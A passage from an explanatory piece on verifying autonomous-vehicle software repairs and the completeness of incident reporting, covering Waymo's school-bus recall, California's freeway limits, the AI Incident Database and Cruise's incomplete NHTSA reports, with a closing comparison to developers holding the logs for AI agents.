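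Repairs need the same scrutiny as new features, but they often get less time. Three days after the November update, cars entered closed lanes again. An earlier repair addressed cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo released that repair in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the repair worked, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo had deployed it.

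California's regulators want evidence that Waymo's cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before the cars return to the state's freeways, Potter reports. Their order also bars driverless testing on those freeways, according to the Associated Press. Ordinary driving may involve too few closures to provide that evidence quickly. Staged closures and simulation can provide more, but they cover only the cone arrangements that someone thought to include.

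The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of AI failures, groups the 13 construction-zone events into one record. This makes it easy to see the connection between the events in Phoenix and the Bay Area, which no single trial would show. However, counting records would understate the number of cars involved.

The completeness of a report depends on the company that files it. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Koopman asks why Waymo did not file its quick fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it has made others that the public doesn't know about. Developers usually hold the logs for software agents too, so outsiders would find it hard to verify what Anthropic says about how its own models behaved. The UK institute could replay its incident because it had run the test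 itself.
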